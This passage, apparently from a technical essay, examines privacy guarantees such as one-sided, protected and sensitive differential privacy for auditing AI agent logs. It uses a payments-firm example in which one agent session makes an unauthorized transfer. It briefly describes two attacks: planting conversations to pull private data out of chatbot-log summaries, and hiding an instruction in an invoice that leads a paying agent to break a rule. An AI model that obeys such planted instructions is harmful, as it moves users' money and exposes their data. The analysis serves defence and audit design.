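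They ran the same attack on Urania. At epsilon 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. At epsilon 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Epsilons this large provide practically no formal privacy guarantee, yet the noise at epsilon 25 still made the attacker's answers unreliable. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both the attack paper and Urania, so a comparison by an uninvolved group would be useful.

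### A test with planted strings

Private information can also leak without an attacker. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted identifying strings, such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarized each by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their published summary.

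Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postal code or planted string. No planted string appeared in the remaining 32 summaries. He concludes that simple safeguards can eliminate the measured leakage.

The minimum size probably contributed little to this, since it doesn't stop a summary from quoting one of the group's members. Mehta tested it only together with the removal of strings, but his figures let us roughly separate the two effects if both runs used the same clusters. All 32 of the published clusters contained planted strings, and only two of the original 52 had not leaked any. At least 30 of the 32 must therefore have leaked before the removal step, even though each had 25 or more conversations.

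The removal step's task was easy because Mehta's patterns covered the strings he had planted. It would miss a description such as "the only plumber in town who takes card payments." The 96% leak rate is also weak evidence about systems like Clio, which paraphrase. Mehta himself says high leakage is expected when summaries quote conversations.

The minimum size did reduce coverage, removing 22 of the 54 clusters (41%). Those clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they held a similarly small share of the conversations. In an agent log, an unusual violation would probably be in a cluster this small.

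### Why a threshold can fail in both directions

These results show that a threshold can hide a rare violation from an auditor and still fail to protect a person from an attacker. A threshold only requires that a record be grouped with enough similar ones. The violating session has no similar records, and an auditor who doesn't know what it looks like can't create them. An attacker who already knows something about Ms. Ruiz can create the 49 similar records needed to meet the threshold.

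A higher minimum doesn't resolve this. If the payments firm raised it from 50 to 500, an attacker would need ten times as many planted sessions, which automated accounts might provide. A violation would also have to occur in 500 sessions of the same kind before the auditor learned of it. Adding noise, as in the formula for T, protects people against planted sessions, but a single violation stays just as hidden from the auditor.

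None of these studies tested agent logs, where the risks could be greater. An attacker has to use a chatbot to plant text in its log, but an agent that pays invoices also reads documents from strangers, so someone might be able to plant instructions in the log by sending invoices to the firm's users. However, agent sessions contain structured data such as amounts and tool names, which the firm could summarize with fixed categories and noisy counts instead of free text. An attack like the one on Clio would then have no written summary to manipulate.

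### Shielding rare events on purpose

AlignDP, a design from December 2025, separates events by rarity and is meant to hide the rare ones. Its aim is therefore the opposite of detection, since it would hide an event such as one unauthorized transfer among a million sessions.

A privacy guarantee for a system that treats common and rare events differently must also cover whether an event is common or rare. Suppose a session with a common event sends a noisy report, while a session with a rare event always sends a blank. Two rare events are then impossible to tell apart, so epsilon between them is zero. But local differential privacy requires the limit of e^ε to hold between any two possible records, and a common event never produces a blank. Anyone who sees a blank knows that the event was rare, so epsilon between a rare and a common event is infinite. A theorem that compares rare events only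 with each other would not establish differential privacy for the whole system.

There are two ways to fix this. Sessions with common events could also send blanks some of the time, which makes the statistics on common events less accurate. Or a trusted log holder could collect all the records and publish only totals for the common events. If the log holder uses the log to decide which events are rare, a single session can change whether an event counts as rare, and the log holder needs noise and a delta to conceal this, as in the formula for T. If it instead fixes the list of rare events in advance and never reports them, the report reveals nothing about them at any epsilon, so the auditor can't learn about them from it however often they occur.

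## Guarantees that protect everyone except rule-breakers

Differential privacy hides September's unauthorized transfer because it treats the logs with and without the violating session as neighbors. Several groups of researchers have therefore changed which datasets count as neighbors. In the simplest version, two logs are neighbors only if they differ in one innocent session. The limit of e^ε then protects only innocent sessions. The proof that a single violation must stay hidden no longer works, because the two logs it compares are not neighbors.

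Under this version, the payments firm can publish the exact number of sessions with an unauthorized transfer. Adding or removing an innocent session leaves that number at one, so its sensitivity is zero and the firm doesn't need to add noise. The firm can also name the violating session, as long as its session number doesn't depend on the other sessions. In both cases, epsilon is zero for every innocent session.

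These guarantees work only if a fixed rule can decide from a session's own record whether it contains a violation, and all the definitions below assume such a rule. When a record is suspicious only by comparison with others, an innocent session can affect whether another session looks suspicious, and an exact answer may reveal the innocent session.

The published methods nevertheless add noise or withhold some violations. Their reasons for doing so don't always apply to agent logs.

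### A search with a limited number of inspections

Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) wrote *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* with counterterrorism and epidemics in mind. In their model, an agency holds data on a network of people and the contacts between them, such as phone calls. Each person is either a target or protected, and the agency can learn which only through costly measures such as surveillance or a medical test. The private data are each person's contacts.

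Two networks are neighbors if they have the same targets and differ only in the contacts of one protected person. A search satisfies *protected differential privacy* if the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε between neighbors. The definition protects every contact that involves a protected person, including contacts with targets, but not contacts between two targets.

The definition gives no guarantee about who is a target, because neighboring networks always have the same targets. It never compares a network in which Ms. Ruiz is a target with one in which she isn't. Kearns and colleagues call this inherent in the problem, since the purpose of the search is to identify targets.

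Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives an example of what the definition does protect. Suppose you have a rare, stigmatized disease and have talked to your uncle, a specialist in it, and your small-town doctor. If the police arrest both of them for Medicare fraud related to the disease, your neighbors may work out that you are the link between them.

The search has four steps:

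1. The agency starts from a known target and investigates that person's contacts. Whenever a contact turns out to be a target, it investigates that person's contacts too, until none are left.
2. It gives everyone it has not yet investigated a closeness score, such as the number of contacts they share with the known targets.
3. It adds Laplace noise to each score and investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a new target.
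4. It returns to the first step with the new target.

The first step needs no noise because it moves only from one target to another, so innocent people's contacts don't affect which connected group of targets it finds. If your uncle and your doctor have no direct contact, this step would never go from one to the other through you. The doctor could come up only in the third step, where you add one to the doctor's score. One protected person can change a target's score by at most one, so noise of scale 1/ε can hide that contribution. For a search that finds k separate groups of targets, Kearns and colleagues put the total epsilon at (k − 1)ε, no matter how many people the agency investigates.

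The researchers tested the search on two real networks. One links 956,043 scientific authors through 3.7 million coauthorships, and the other links 235,710 film actors through 4.6 million joint appearances. Neither network has natural targets, so the researchers created some by simulating an infection that spread from person to person. They then declared some infected people immune, which broke the targets into separate groups. They ran the private search 200 times. The noise had a scale of 20, which gave an epsilon of 0.05 per new group.

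The paper describes the results for the actors and says those for the authors were quite similar. When one group of targets was much larger than the rest, the private search found almost as many targets as a search without noise that used the same number of investigations. The total factor e^ε averaged about 1.17. At that value, an innocent person's contacts could make any consequence for that person at most about 17% more likely. When the targets formed several groups of similar size, the private search found somewhat fewer than the search without noise. When all the groups were small, both searches found only a few targets. The factor e^ε stayed below 2 throughout.

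These factors may be too low. A lemma in the paper's appendix assigns twice as much epsilon to picking the highest noisy score, which would raise 1.17 to about 1.37 and the upper limit from 2 to 4. The simulated infection placed the targets close together, which made shared contacts a useful clue, but violations by agents may not cluster.

The guarantee covers only the list of targets that the search produces. It does not protect innocent people from the agency that investigates them during the search, or from acquaintances who notice the investigation.

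Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could avoid the problem by investigating everyone. The list of targets would not depend on anyone's contacts, so epsilon would be zero. They reject this option because of its cost and because background checks on an entire population may be indefensible.

If a program can recognize the violation, the payments firm can check all million sessions and doesn't need a search. The method could still help if only a human can tell whether a session contains a violation. Suppose the firm has found one fraudulent account and its staff can read 200 more sessions. They could start with accounts that share payees with the known one and use noisy scores to decide where to look next.

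### The exclusion attack

A list of exempt records can reveal something about the records that are not on it. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack in *One-Sided Differential Privacy*, a 2017 paper with the same title as Steinke's. Their example is a building system that tracks where people are but keeps visits to the smokers' lounge secret. Alice asks the system where Bob is. If it refuses to answer only when he is in the lounge, she can infer from a refusal that he is there.

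Their remedy is to withhold some harmless answers too. A policy marks each record as sensitive or non-sensitive. The system never releases a sensitive record, and releases each non-sensitive record in full with probability 1 − e^(−ε). Alice gets no answer if Bob is in the lounge, and if he is elsewhere she still gets none with probability e^(−ε). A refusal therefore raises the odds that he is in the lounge by a factor of e^ε. If Alice initially put the chance at 10%, a refusal at ε = 1 raises it to 23%.

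The general definition, *one-sided differential privacy*, takes a dataset D and replaces one sensitive record with any other record, sensitive or not, to get D′. For every such pair, it requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If the new record is non-sensitive, the inequality does not have to hold in the other direction. Any output that is possible with a sensitive record must remain possible when a non-sensitive one replaces it, but a non-sensitive record may lead to an output that a sensitive one never could, such as its own release in full.

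### What one-sided privacy costs an auditor

To apply this to the September log, the firm would mark innocent sessions as sensitive and violating sessions as non-sensitive. It would then release each violating session with the following probability:

| Epsilon | Chance that a violation is released |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2.3 | 90% |
| 4.6 | 99% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% |

Under one-sided privacy at epsilon 1, the auditor has a 37% chance of never seeing September's only violation. Reducing this chance to 1% takes an epsilon of ln(100), or about 4.6. Even at epsilon 1, one-sided privacy is far better for the auditor than ordinary differential privacy, under which an auditor with a 1% false alarm rate would miss the violation at least 97.3% of the time. One-sided privacy also produces no false alarms, because any record the auditor receives is true.

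No other method can do much better under this definition. Take a clean log and replace one innocent session with a violating one. If the chance of a false alarm on the clean log is f, the chance of no alarm is 1 − f, and the definition requires

1 − f ≤ e^ε · miss rate

At epsilon 1, the miss rate is therefore at least 36.8% with no false alarms. Allowing a false alarm rate of 1% lowers this minimum only slightly, to 36.4%.

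The firm can also publish a count of violations instead of the sessions. Doudalis and colleagues add noise that is always negative and has the same exponential decay as one side of Laplace noise. The published figure never exceeds the true count, so any figure above zero proves that a violation occurred. With k violations, the figure is above zero with probability 1 − e^(−εk). At epsilon 1, five violations give the auditor proof 99.3% of the time, while an ordinary Laplace count needs eight violations for a reliable alarm.

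In the building, random omissions hide the fact that Bob was in the lounge, which a missing answer could otherwise reveal. The firm withholds 37% of violations from the September log's list, but without these omissions a session's absence could reveal only that it was innocent, which most users would be happy for anyone to know.

Leaving someone off a list of violations can reveal private information. Suppose Ms. Ruiz's employer sees a payment to a clinic, and she says the AI agent sent it without her permission. If a complete list of unauthorized transfers doesn't include her session, the employer learns that she approved the payment. If the list randomly omitted some violations, her explanation would remain plausible. A firm should choose one-sided privacy only if cases like this matter enough to justify missing violations.

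Doudalis and colleagues tested their methods mainly on statistics about whole datasets. One dataset contained 585,000 daily trajectories of people in a university building, reconstructed from their Wi-Fi connections. When many of the trajectories were non-sensitive, a classifier trained on a released sample distinguished residents from visitors about as well as one trained on all the non-sensitive data. A differentially private classifier did little better than guessing. But for simpler counts, methods that used only the non-sensitive records were less accurate than ordinary differential privacy when fewer than about a quarter of the records were non-sensitive. In the payments firm's log, only one session in a million is exempt, so these gains in accuracy don't carry over to statistics about all sessions.

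### Leaks between related records

The protection against exclusion attacks assumes that the attacker knows of no connection between the target's record and the others. Doudalis and colleagues give the example of a harmless location that people can reach only through sensitive ones. Releasing the record of a visit there reveals with certainty that the person had just been somewhere sensitive.

Lee and Smith (2021), in *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy*, calculate how much such connections reveal. They consider a building where one application receives the usual starting time in each office and another receives the share of the day for which the office is occupied. Call the starting time record i and the occupancy record j. Let a be the chance that record i is sensitive if record j is, and b the chance that record i is sensitive if record j is not.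 If the system withholds record i, the odds that record j is sensitive change by a factor of

(a(e^ε − 1) + 1) / (b(e^ε − 1) + 1)

If it releases record i, the factor is

(1 − a) / (1 − b)

The second factor doesn't contain epsilon, so a stricter setting makes a release rarer but doesn't reduce what it reveals.

Suppose a is 80%, b is 20%, and an attacker starts out believing there is a 50% chance that record j is sensitive. At epsilon 1, one refusal to release record i raises that chance to 64%. Five refusals in independent queries raise it to 80%, because together they have the same effect as one refusal at epsilon 5. Releasing record i lowers the chance to 20% at any epsilon. If a were 20% and b were 80%, releasing record i would raise it to 80%.

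If applications share their answers, the factors multiply. Lee and Smith therefore propose setting each record's epsilon so that the total information leaked, including through related records, stays below a chosen limit. They derive the formulas but report no tests on real building data, and they assume the system's operator knows how strongly the records depend on each other.

Agent memory links sessions in this way. If an agent saves a clinic bill during an innocent session and reuses it in a violating one, releasing the violating session exposes the bill, even though the innocent session formally keeps its full protection.

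### Noisy group search

*Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) considers an auditor who can ask only about groups of records. It starts from group testing, a method proposed during World War II to screen US draftees for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood from several people, test the mixture once, and test the individuals only if the result was positive.

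Bittner and colleagues call two datasets *anomaly-restricted neighbors* if both contain the anomaly and they differ in one other record. The usual limit of e^ε applies to these pairs. Normal records score at or below a known lower threshold, and the anomaly scores at or above a known upper one. Because this rule is fixed, what they call an anomaly is a violation in the sense used here.

The search keeps a probability for each record that it is the anomaly and updates these probabilities in rounds:

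1. At the start, all records are equally likely.
2. The search shuffles the records and splits them into two groups, each with about half of the total probability.
3. A sensor reports the highest score in each group, with Laplace noise added to both scores.
4. The search uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities in the group that looks more likely to contain the anomaly and lower them in the other.
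5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until one record is likely enough or the privacy budget runs out.

Because of the noise, the search can never rule out a group completely, unlike an ordinary binary search. A record that loses probability after one misleading answer can recover it in later rounds. An innocent record belongs to only one of the two groups, so each round uses ε of the privacy budget, and t rounds use tε.

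The noise must be large enough to hide an innocent record with the highest score a normal record can have, so its scale is the lower threshold divided by ε. If a program scores each session one for an unauthorized transfer and zero otherwise, the lower threshold is zero and the search needs no noise. The auditor could then find one violating session among a million with 20 exact yes-or-no answers, with zero privacy loss (ε) for every innocent session.

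When innocent sessions also have substantial scores, the search can require a very large total epsilon. In one test dataset, the upper threshold was about 65% above the lower one. With an epsilon of 1 per round, the paper's formula then allows each round to point to the wrong group up to 35% of the time. For a million sessions and a final error of 1%, the bound on the average number of rounds is about 400, which gives a total epsilon of about 400. Using a larger epsilon in each round reduces the total to about 200 at best, which still offers no meaningful protection. The bound applies to a simplified version of the search, and the full version may need fewer rounds.

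Bittner and colleagues ran experiments on a Yahoo collection of datasets with labeled anomalies. They kept only the largest anomaly in each dataset and calculated the two thresholds from the data, which gave the search information that a real auditor would often lack. They ran each setting 100 times and counted a run as successful if the anomaly was among the four most likely records. Errors fell steeply as the gap between the thresholds grew. When the privacy budget forced the search to stop early, it often missed the anomaly. Three of the four records in a successful result were innocent, and the guarantee does not cover any later screening of them.

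The search also assumes that there is exactly one anomaly. If unauthorized transfers occur independently and average one a month, about 37% of months have exactly one, 37% have none, and 26% have two or more. In a month with none, the noisy search would still return the most likely sessions, all of them innocent. Bittner and colleagues suggest dividing the data into parts that probably contain one anomaly each, but some of those parts would contain none.

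Finally, the method relies on a sensor that measures groups without first measuring individuals. No such sensor exists for the September log, because the firm already has a record of every session.

### Whether innocence is a secret

Under protected and anomaly-restricted privacy, the same people are exempt from protection in any two neighboring datasets. An innocent record therefore never becomes a violating one between neighbors, so both definitions permit a complete and exact list of violators. One-sided privacy also compares datasets in which an innocent record is replaced by a violating one, so an algorithm that satisfies it must hide who is innocent.

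A guarantee can also do the opposite and protect only the members of a group, which suits cases where being in the group is sensitive and being outside it is not. Tirmazi (2025) discusses this as asymmetric differential privacy in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, with HIV patients as one example. A survey method by Mangat achieves it by always recording a true "yes" and changing some "no" answers to "yes" at random, so anyone recorded as a "yes" could be a "no" whose answer was changed.

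These choices would have very different consequences for an auditor. The table assumes one violation among a million sessions and a program that can check every session.

| Approach | What it hides | The auditor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Protected or anomaly-restricted privacy | Other facts about innocent sessions | The violation and nothing else |
| One-sided privacy, epsilon 4.6 | Also who is innocent | The violation, with a 1% chance that it is missing |
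| Mangat's method, 1% random additions | Who is a violator | The violation and about 10,000 innocent sessions |

For most violations by agents, innocence does not need to be kept secret, and the approach in the first row fits best. Mangat's method is the worst fit for accountability because it gives a violator an excuse. But it hides some information that the other approaches reveal completely, which matters if being on the list hurts someone who did nothing wrong.

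### The blameless user

Exempting violators from a privacy guarantee is easiest to defend when the records belong to the violators themselves. Kearns and colleagues write that few people would claim privacy rights for actual terrorists. But when an AI agent breaks a rule, most of the private data in the session log belongs to other people.

Suppose the unauthorized transfer in September happened because someone hid an instruction in an invoice sent to Ms. Ruiz. She lost money, and the session also contains her mail, her account balance and a clinic bill. Under a rule that exempts the whole session, the audit could harm her again, because the firm could release all of this without violating the guarantee.

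The original work includes blameless targets, such as infected people in an epidemic, and Kearns and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between controlling a disease and protecting the privacy of those who have it. A health agency needs to know who is infected to treat them, but an auditor may need to know what the agent did without needing to know anything about Ms. Ruiz.

The exemption could help an attacker. Someone who wanted the contents of her session exposed could send her an invoice designed to make the agent break a rule. A guarantee that covers only innocent sessions would then stop protecting her because of something the attacker did. None of the three definitions covers this case, because each takes the set of exempt records as given.

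The privacy unit also affects how much protection a violation removes. If the unit is a user and one violation exempts the user from protection, a customer with 12 sessions loses protection for all of them because an agent made a single mistake. If the unit is a session, she loses protection only for the session where the mistake occurred.

The detector's mistakes expose more people. A program with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 100 of the million sessions. If the firm defines exempt sessions as those the program flags, it can release all 100 and still satisfy the guarantee, even though about 100 innocent users would lose protection to catch one real violation.

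A better rule would separate the agent's conduct from the user's data. Two logs could count as neighbors if they differ in the private content of any one session, including a violating one, but record the same conduct by the agent. The firm could then publish a session number, the rule the agent broke and the step where this happened, while still protecting the clinic bill. Protected differential privacy already does something similar when it protects a contact between a target and an innocent person. Doudalis and colleagues mention Blowfish privacy, in which a policy specifies which properties of a record are sensitive, but every record gets the same level of protection. They leave policies that go beyond whole records to future work.

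An agent's conduct is hard to separate completely from the content it handles. Whether Ms. Ruiz authorized a transfer depends on what she wrote in her mail. A flag for "shared a medical record without consent" reveals that the session contained a medical record. The guarantee allows such a flag to be published exactly only if the definition treats that fact as part of the agent's conduct. A broader label, such as "shared data without consent," reveals less but also gives the auditor less information. Nobody appears to have tested a definition like this on agent logs, and even a good one would not settle who may later open the full record.

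### Who writes the rule

The log holder chooses the rule that decides which sessions lose protection, and the mathematics doesn't limit that choice. If a policy made all but one of the million sessions non-sensitive, the firm could release about 632,000 complete sessions at epsilon 1 and still satisfy one-sided privacy. A less obvious abuse would be a rule that removes protection from any session in which a user complains about the firm.

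Doudalis and colleagues prove that when releases use different policies, the combined guarantee covers only records that every policy marks as sensitive. If even one of the firm's rules exempts a session, the combined guarantee does not protect that session. An auditor who approves ten narrow rules one at a time could therefore create a much broader exemption than anyone intended.

Kearns and colleagues reply in part that the line between protected and unprotected people already exists. In their model, people have protection "by law, policy, or choice," and the algorithm takes that line as given. They also argue that debates about privacy are too often all or nothing, and that an explicit trade-off is an improvement. In an article published by AAU, an association of American research universities, Roth describes the aim as catching terrorists with as little intrusion as possible. By this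 standard, their search should be compared with an ordinary search, which protects nobody.

That comparison is fair for an agency that would search the network anyway. But the model also assumes that an investigation always correctly determines whether someone is a target. Lawfare's *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys with Minimal Harm* describes the method as distinguishing "good guys" from "bad guys," which suggests more certainty than most investigations can provide.

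Doudalis and colleagues cite privacy laws and people's own decisions to opt out as sources of policies. They accept that writing comprehensive policies remains an open problem, and suggest that machine learning might help. Users would find a learned policy harder to challenge than a written one, because they couldn't easily tell in advance what would make them lose their protection.

Bittner and colleagues also leave the decision to institutions. In a one-page abstract from 2017, *Differentially Private Noisy Search with Applications to Anomaly Detection*, they write that further investigation of an anomaly would depend on "the context and relevant policies." In the later paper, they also expect any further screening to follow appropriate policies.

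These replies are reasonable for work on mathematical definitions, but they don't answer the objection. Agent logs have one advantage over counterterrorism data, which is that many violations can be defined by narrow rules before anyone looks at the logs. The firm, the auditor and representatives of the users could agree on a rule such as "the agent sent a transfer with no matching authorization," publish it, and apply it only to later sessions. Under the simplest version of the exemption, the firm can also publish the exact number of sessions each rule exempts every month without reducing innocent users' privacy. Outsiders could then see if a rule meant to catch one session in a million began to exempt thousands.

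## When a record is suspicious only by comparison with others

A fixed rule covers only misconduct that somebody thought to write down. Suppose an agent pays a new supplier $19,600 in 40 transfers of $490 within two minutes. The user approved the total and the payments firm has no rule against splitting payments, so this is not a violation. But no other session that month looks like it, and an auditor would want to know about the anomaly. The supplier's bank may limit the size of transfers, or somebody may be trying to avoid a check on larger ones.

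### Why a fixed list of exempt sessions fails

To decide whether a session is unusual, the firm has to compare it with others. It could describe each session by a few numbers, such as the amount, the number of transfers and the hour. It could then call a session anomalous if at most 100 sessions, including itself, lie within a chosen distance of it.

Suppose a borderline session has exactly 100 sessions within this distance, and an innocent session of Ms. Ruiz's would be the 101st. Adding her session changes the borderline session's label from anomalous to normal. If the firm publishes the exact label, a reader who knows all the other sessions learns for certain whether hers is in the log. Publishing the label therefore violates a guarantee that exempts only rule-breakers, because that guarantee should have protected her.

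Writing the list of exempt sessions in advance doesn't solve this, because a split payment might be an anomaly in September and ordinary in December, after many suppliers have started asking for small transfers. The firm could draw up the list from the September log instead, but the list would then leak information in the same way as the exact label.

### Sensitive privacy

Asif and colleagues designed *sensitive privacy* for this problem in the same 2019 paper where they proved the limit on yes-or-no answers. The definition has three parts.

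The first is the neighbor count from the example, with a neighbor limit β (there 100) and a radius r.

The second part adds a safety margin, k. A record is *k-sensitive* if adding or removing at most k records could produce a dataset that contains it as a normal record. Under this anomaly definition, a record is k-sensitive exactly when at least β + 1 − k records lie within the radius. With β at 100 and k at 10, a session is sensitive if it has at least 91 sessions within the radius. Every normal session is therefore sensitive, and so are anomalies close to normal.

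The third part changes which datasets count as neighbors. In ordinary differential privacy, two logs are neighbors if they differ in one session. Sensitive privacy also requires that session to be k-sensitive in at least one of the two logs. The usual limit of e^ε applies between neighbors, so the limit is e^(εd) between logs connected by a shortest path of d steps, where each step goes from one log to a neighbor.

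A normal session thus gets the same guarantee as under differential privacy. For an isolated session, the logs with and without it have no direct line between them, and any route between them is long, so the firm's answers on the two logs can differ greatly.

### How the firm answers

The auditor asks whether a record with particular values is in the log as an anomaly. The firm works out the true answer, and then λ, the smallest number of lines it would have to cross to reach a log with the opposite answer. It gives the wrong answer with probability

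e^(−ε(λ−1)) / (1 + e^ε)

Under ordinary differential privacy, deleting a session that has no exact duplicates reverses the correct answer in one step, so λ is 1. The yes-or-no argument then implies that the answer is wrong at least 43.8% of the time at epsilon 0.25.

Now suppose that the firm uses sensitive privacy with β at 100 and k at 10, and that 50 sessions lie within the radius of the unusual one. The unusual session isn't sensitive, so deleting it now takes more than one step. The firm would first have to add 41 similar sessions to bring the number within the radius to 91, and could then delete the unusual session in the 42nd step. Making it normal by adding sessions would take 51 steps. So λ is 42, and the chance of a wrong answer is 0.0015%. The paper's general bound, for k up to 10 and up to 50 sessions within the radius, is looser, at 0.0045%.

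The exact λ is hard to compute because every session added along the way must also be sensitive, so Asif and colleagues use a formula that never exceeds the true λ. An underestimate makes the answers less accurate but doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the formula never gives less than 1 and never changes by more than 1 across a line.

The gain in accuracy has a price, which the same formula shows. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer about an anomaly without duplicates, and the epsilon that the answer really provides for the presence of that session:

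| Sessions within the radius, counting itself | Chance of a wrong answer | Actual epsilon for this session |
|---|---|---|
| 91 to 100 | 43.8% | 0.25 |
| 90 | 34% | 0.66 |
| 80 | 2.8% | 3.5 |
| 70 | 0.23% | 6.1 |
| 50 | 0.0015% | 11.1 |
| 1 | less than one in 10 billion | 23.3 |

In every row, the error is that same minimum, calculated at the actual epsilon, so the limit also applies to sensitive privacy. Sensitive privacy raises epsilon for the isolated session and leaves it at 0.25 for every other session, because adding or removing any other session within the radius changes λ by at most one. This is still much better than raising epsilon to 11.1 for the whole log.

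The table also shows that the firm can't reliably detect some anomalies. An anomaly with 91 to 100 sessions within the radius counts as sensitive, so the firm's answer about it is hardly better than a coin toss. A larger k widens this range. Once k reaches β, every session is sensitive and the guarantee is the same as differential privacy.

### Tests on five datasets

Asif and colleagues tested the mechanism on four real datasets and an artificial one. They first reduced datasets with many attributes to between 6 and 12 attributes. They took the anomalies found by an exact neighbor count as the correct answers, so the tests measure how much the privacy protection reduces accuracy, but not whether the anomalies were actual frauds or tumors.

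The results below are for an epsilon of 0.1 per question:

| Dataset | Records | β | Anomalies | Anomalies detected | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 284,807 | 1,022 | 103 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Truck failures | 60,000 | 282 | 677 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Artificial | 20,000 | 97 | 201 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 55 | 75 | 99.8% | 20% |
| Thyroid disease | 3,772 | 18 | 61 | 89.9% | 31% |

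The best differentially private mechanism detected about 53% of the anomalies in every dataset. The difference from sensitive privacy is large, and it is believable because it follows from the formula. But even under sensitive privacy, four in five flags in the mammography data were false. The mechanism often mislabels normal records just above the neighbor limit because they get the full protection, and normal records far outnumber anomalies.

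Some of the published figures look doubtful. Under each mechanism, the rates for the credit card data are identical to those for the artificial data to four decimal places, which may be a copying error. Asif and colleagues say that the two mechanisms perform equally well on normal records, but the mammography figures work out to about 300 false alarms under sensitive privacy and 1,800 under differential privacy.

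The errors were smallest in the largest datasets, and Asif and colleagues conclude that the method suits big data especially well. The errors shrank because the researchers used a higher neighbor limit, β, for larger datasets, which leaves more room between an isolated record and a sensitive one. But their rule for choosing β would give a limit of only 50 for a log of a million sessions, lower than the limit for the 60,000 trucks. With β at 50, k at 5 and epsilon at 0.1, the answer about a completely isolated session would be wrong about 0.5% of the time. That error rate is low enough for most audits, but much higher than the near-zero rates in the credit card data.

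A follow-up paper by Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou (2021), *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy*, found a weakness when the data has many attributes. In the truck and artificial datasets, most anomalies had very low errors, but some had errors close to those of the differentially private mechanism. These anomalies had almost enough records within the radius to count as normal.

### Questions other than "is this one unusual?"

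An auditor may also want to know how many anomalies there are, or what they have in common. The 2021 paper presents a *lookahead* mechanism that can answer any question about outliers. For each type of record, it checks whether adding or removing n records could make that type normal. If so, it adds Laplace noise to the count for that type; otherwise, it keeps the exact count. It then answers the question from the resulting data.

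This works when only identical records count as similar (a radius of zero) and n is one more than k. The payments firm would need to sort sessions into fixed types, such as "40 or more transfers, at night, to a new payee." With β at 100 and k at 10, the firm would add noise to the count for every type with at least 90 sessions and could publish the exact count for every rarer type. A release threshold, by contrast, withholds the rare types and publishes the common ones. Exact counts give the auditor a clear view of rare behavior, but the sessions in the rarest types have no privacy protection.

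Asif and colleagues prove that the lookahead mechanism generally fails with a larger radius, because the presence or absence of noise can reveal which log the firm holds. Suppose the mechanism adds noise for one type of session in one log but not in another, and a chain of sensitive sessions connects the two logs. Some answers are then possible with the first log but impossible with the second, so the mechanism can't meet the privacy guarantee at any finite epsilon. In the usual case, where similar but not identical sessions count, the firm has only the yes-or-no mechanism.

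### When the log holder cannot find the anomalies

Sensitive privacy assumes that whoever holds the records can identify the anomalies before adding noise. A small firm might want to pay a security company to find the anomalies without showing that company the raw log. But the firm can't exempt them from noise if it doesn't yet know which records they are.

*DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes to solve this in rounds. The data owner sorts its data into ranges of values and counts the records in each. In a learning phase, it sends noisy counts to the analyst, who uses them to estimate how common different values are. In a prediction phase, the owner uses these estimates to convert its counts into anomaly scores, and adds an amount of noise suited to the common values. It then converts the noisy scores back into counts and sends them to the analyst. Unusual values stand out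 because the noise is too small to hide them.

This protects the data from the analyst, which sensitive privacy does not attempt. But its guarantee, *random differential privacy*, is weaker in another way. The limit of e^ε must hold for most pairs of neighboring datasets drawn from the data's distribution, but it can fail for a share γ of them. Mohammady and colleagues say the method works with γ at about 0.2, which would allow failures for about one pair in five. They also claim to protect all benign records with certainty, but in their proof "benign" means frequently observed, so the guarantee does not cover an innocent person whose data are rare.

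They tested the method on data about parking, household electricity, credit card customers and network connections. They report that detection was more accurate than with two standard ways of adding noise, by up to 100% for the parking data, 100% to 500% for the credit card data, and 300% to 600% for network and building monitoring. Those standard methods hide anomalies by design, so even a 600% gain doesn't show that the result is accurate enough to act on.

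### Comparing new records with protected old ones

The conflict is easier to handle if the protected records and the suspicious one are in different datasets. *Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning* (Rauch, Olatunji and Khosla, 2021) scores new records against a reference set of normal ones. The method divides the range of each attribute into equal intervals, which splits the data into a grid of cells, and adds Laplace noise once to the number of reference records in each cell. A new record gets a high score if the nearest well-filled cells are far away.

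The firm could build such a grid from August sessions that its staff had already found normal, and then score September's split payment. The noise hides each August session, but the split payment can stay visible because it is not in the reference set. Scoring more sessions uses no more of the privacy budget, because the firm reuses the same noisy counts. But the guarantee doesn't protect the September sessions, so the firm would have to decide separately who may see their scores.

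Rauch and colleagues tested this on four medical datasets and on Adult, a dataset about people's incomes. The private version came close to ordinary detection at an epsilon of 0.15 with three attributes and 0.3 with eight. On breast cancer data with 30 attributes, one measure of accuracy came close only at an epsilon of 5. Splitting each of 30 attributes into just two intervals produces about a billion cells. With only 285 reference records, nearly all of these cells are empty, yet every one contains noise. On Adult, no version worked acceptably, even without noise, apparently because high earners were not unusual enough in the attributes used.

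These tests were small, with between 6 and 100 outliers in each dataset. The proof also doesn't account for the scaling step. Rauch and colleagues scale each attribute by its exact maximum in the reference set, and a single extreme record can determine that maximum. A firm using the method would need to fix the scale in advance or use some of the privacy budget to estimate it.

### The unusual but innocent person

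Under a fixed rule, innocent users keep their protection however strange their sessions look. Sensitive privacy gives up this promise.

Suppose a woman with a rare disease has an agent pay a specialist abroad, at an hour when few other people use the service. Neither she nor the agent has broken a rule, but she has less protection the more unusual her illness makes her behavior. If only 50 sessions lie within the radius of hers, her epsilon in the table above is 11.1 instead of 0.25. Someone who knew the amount and the time, and initially saw a 1-in-1,000 chance that she had made the payment, could become 98.5% sure after one answer.

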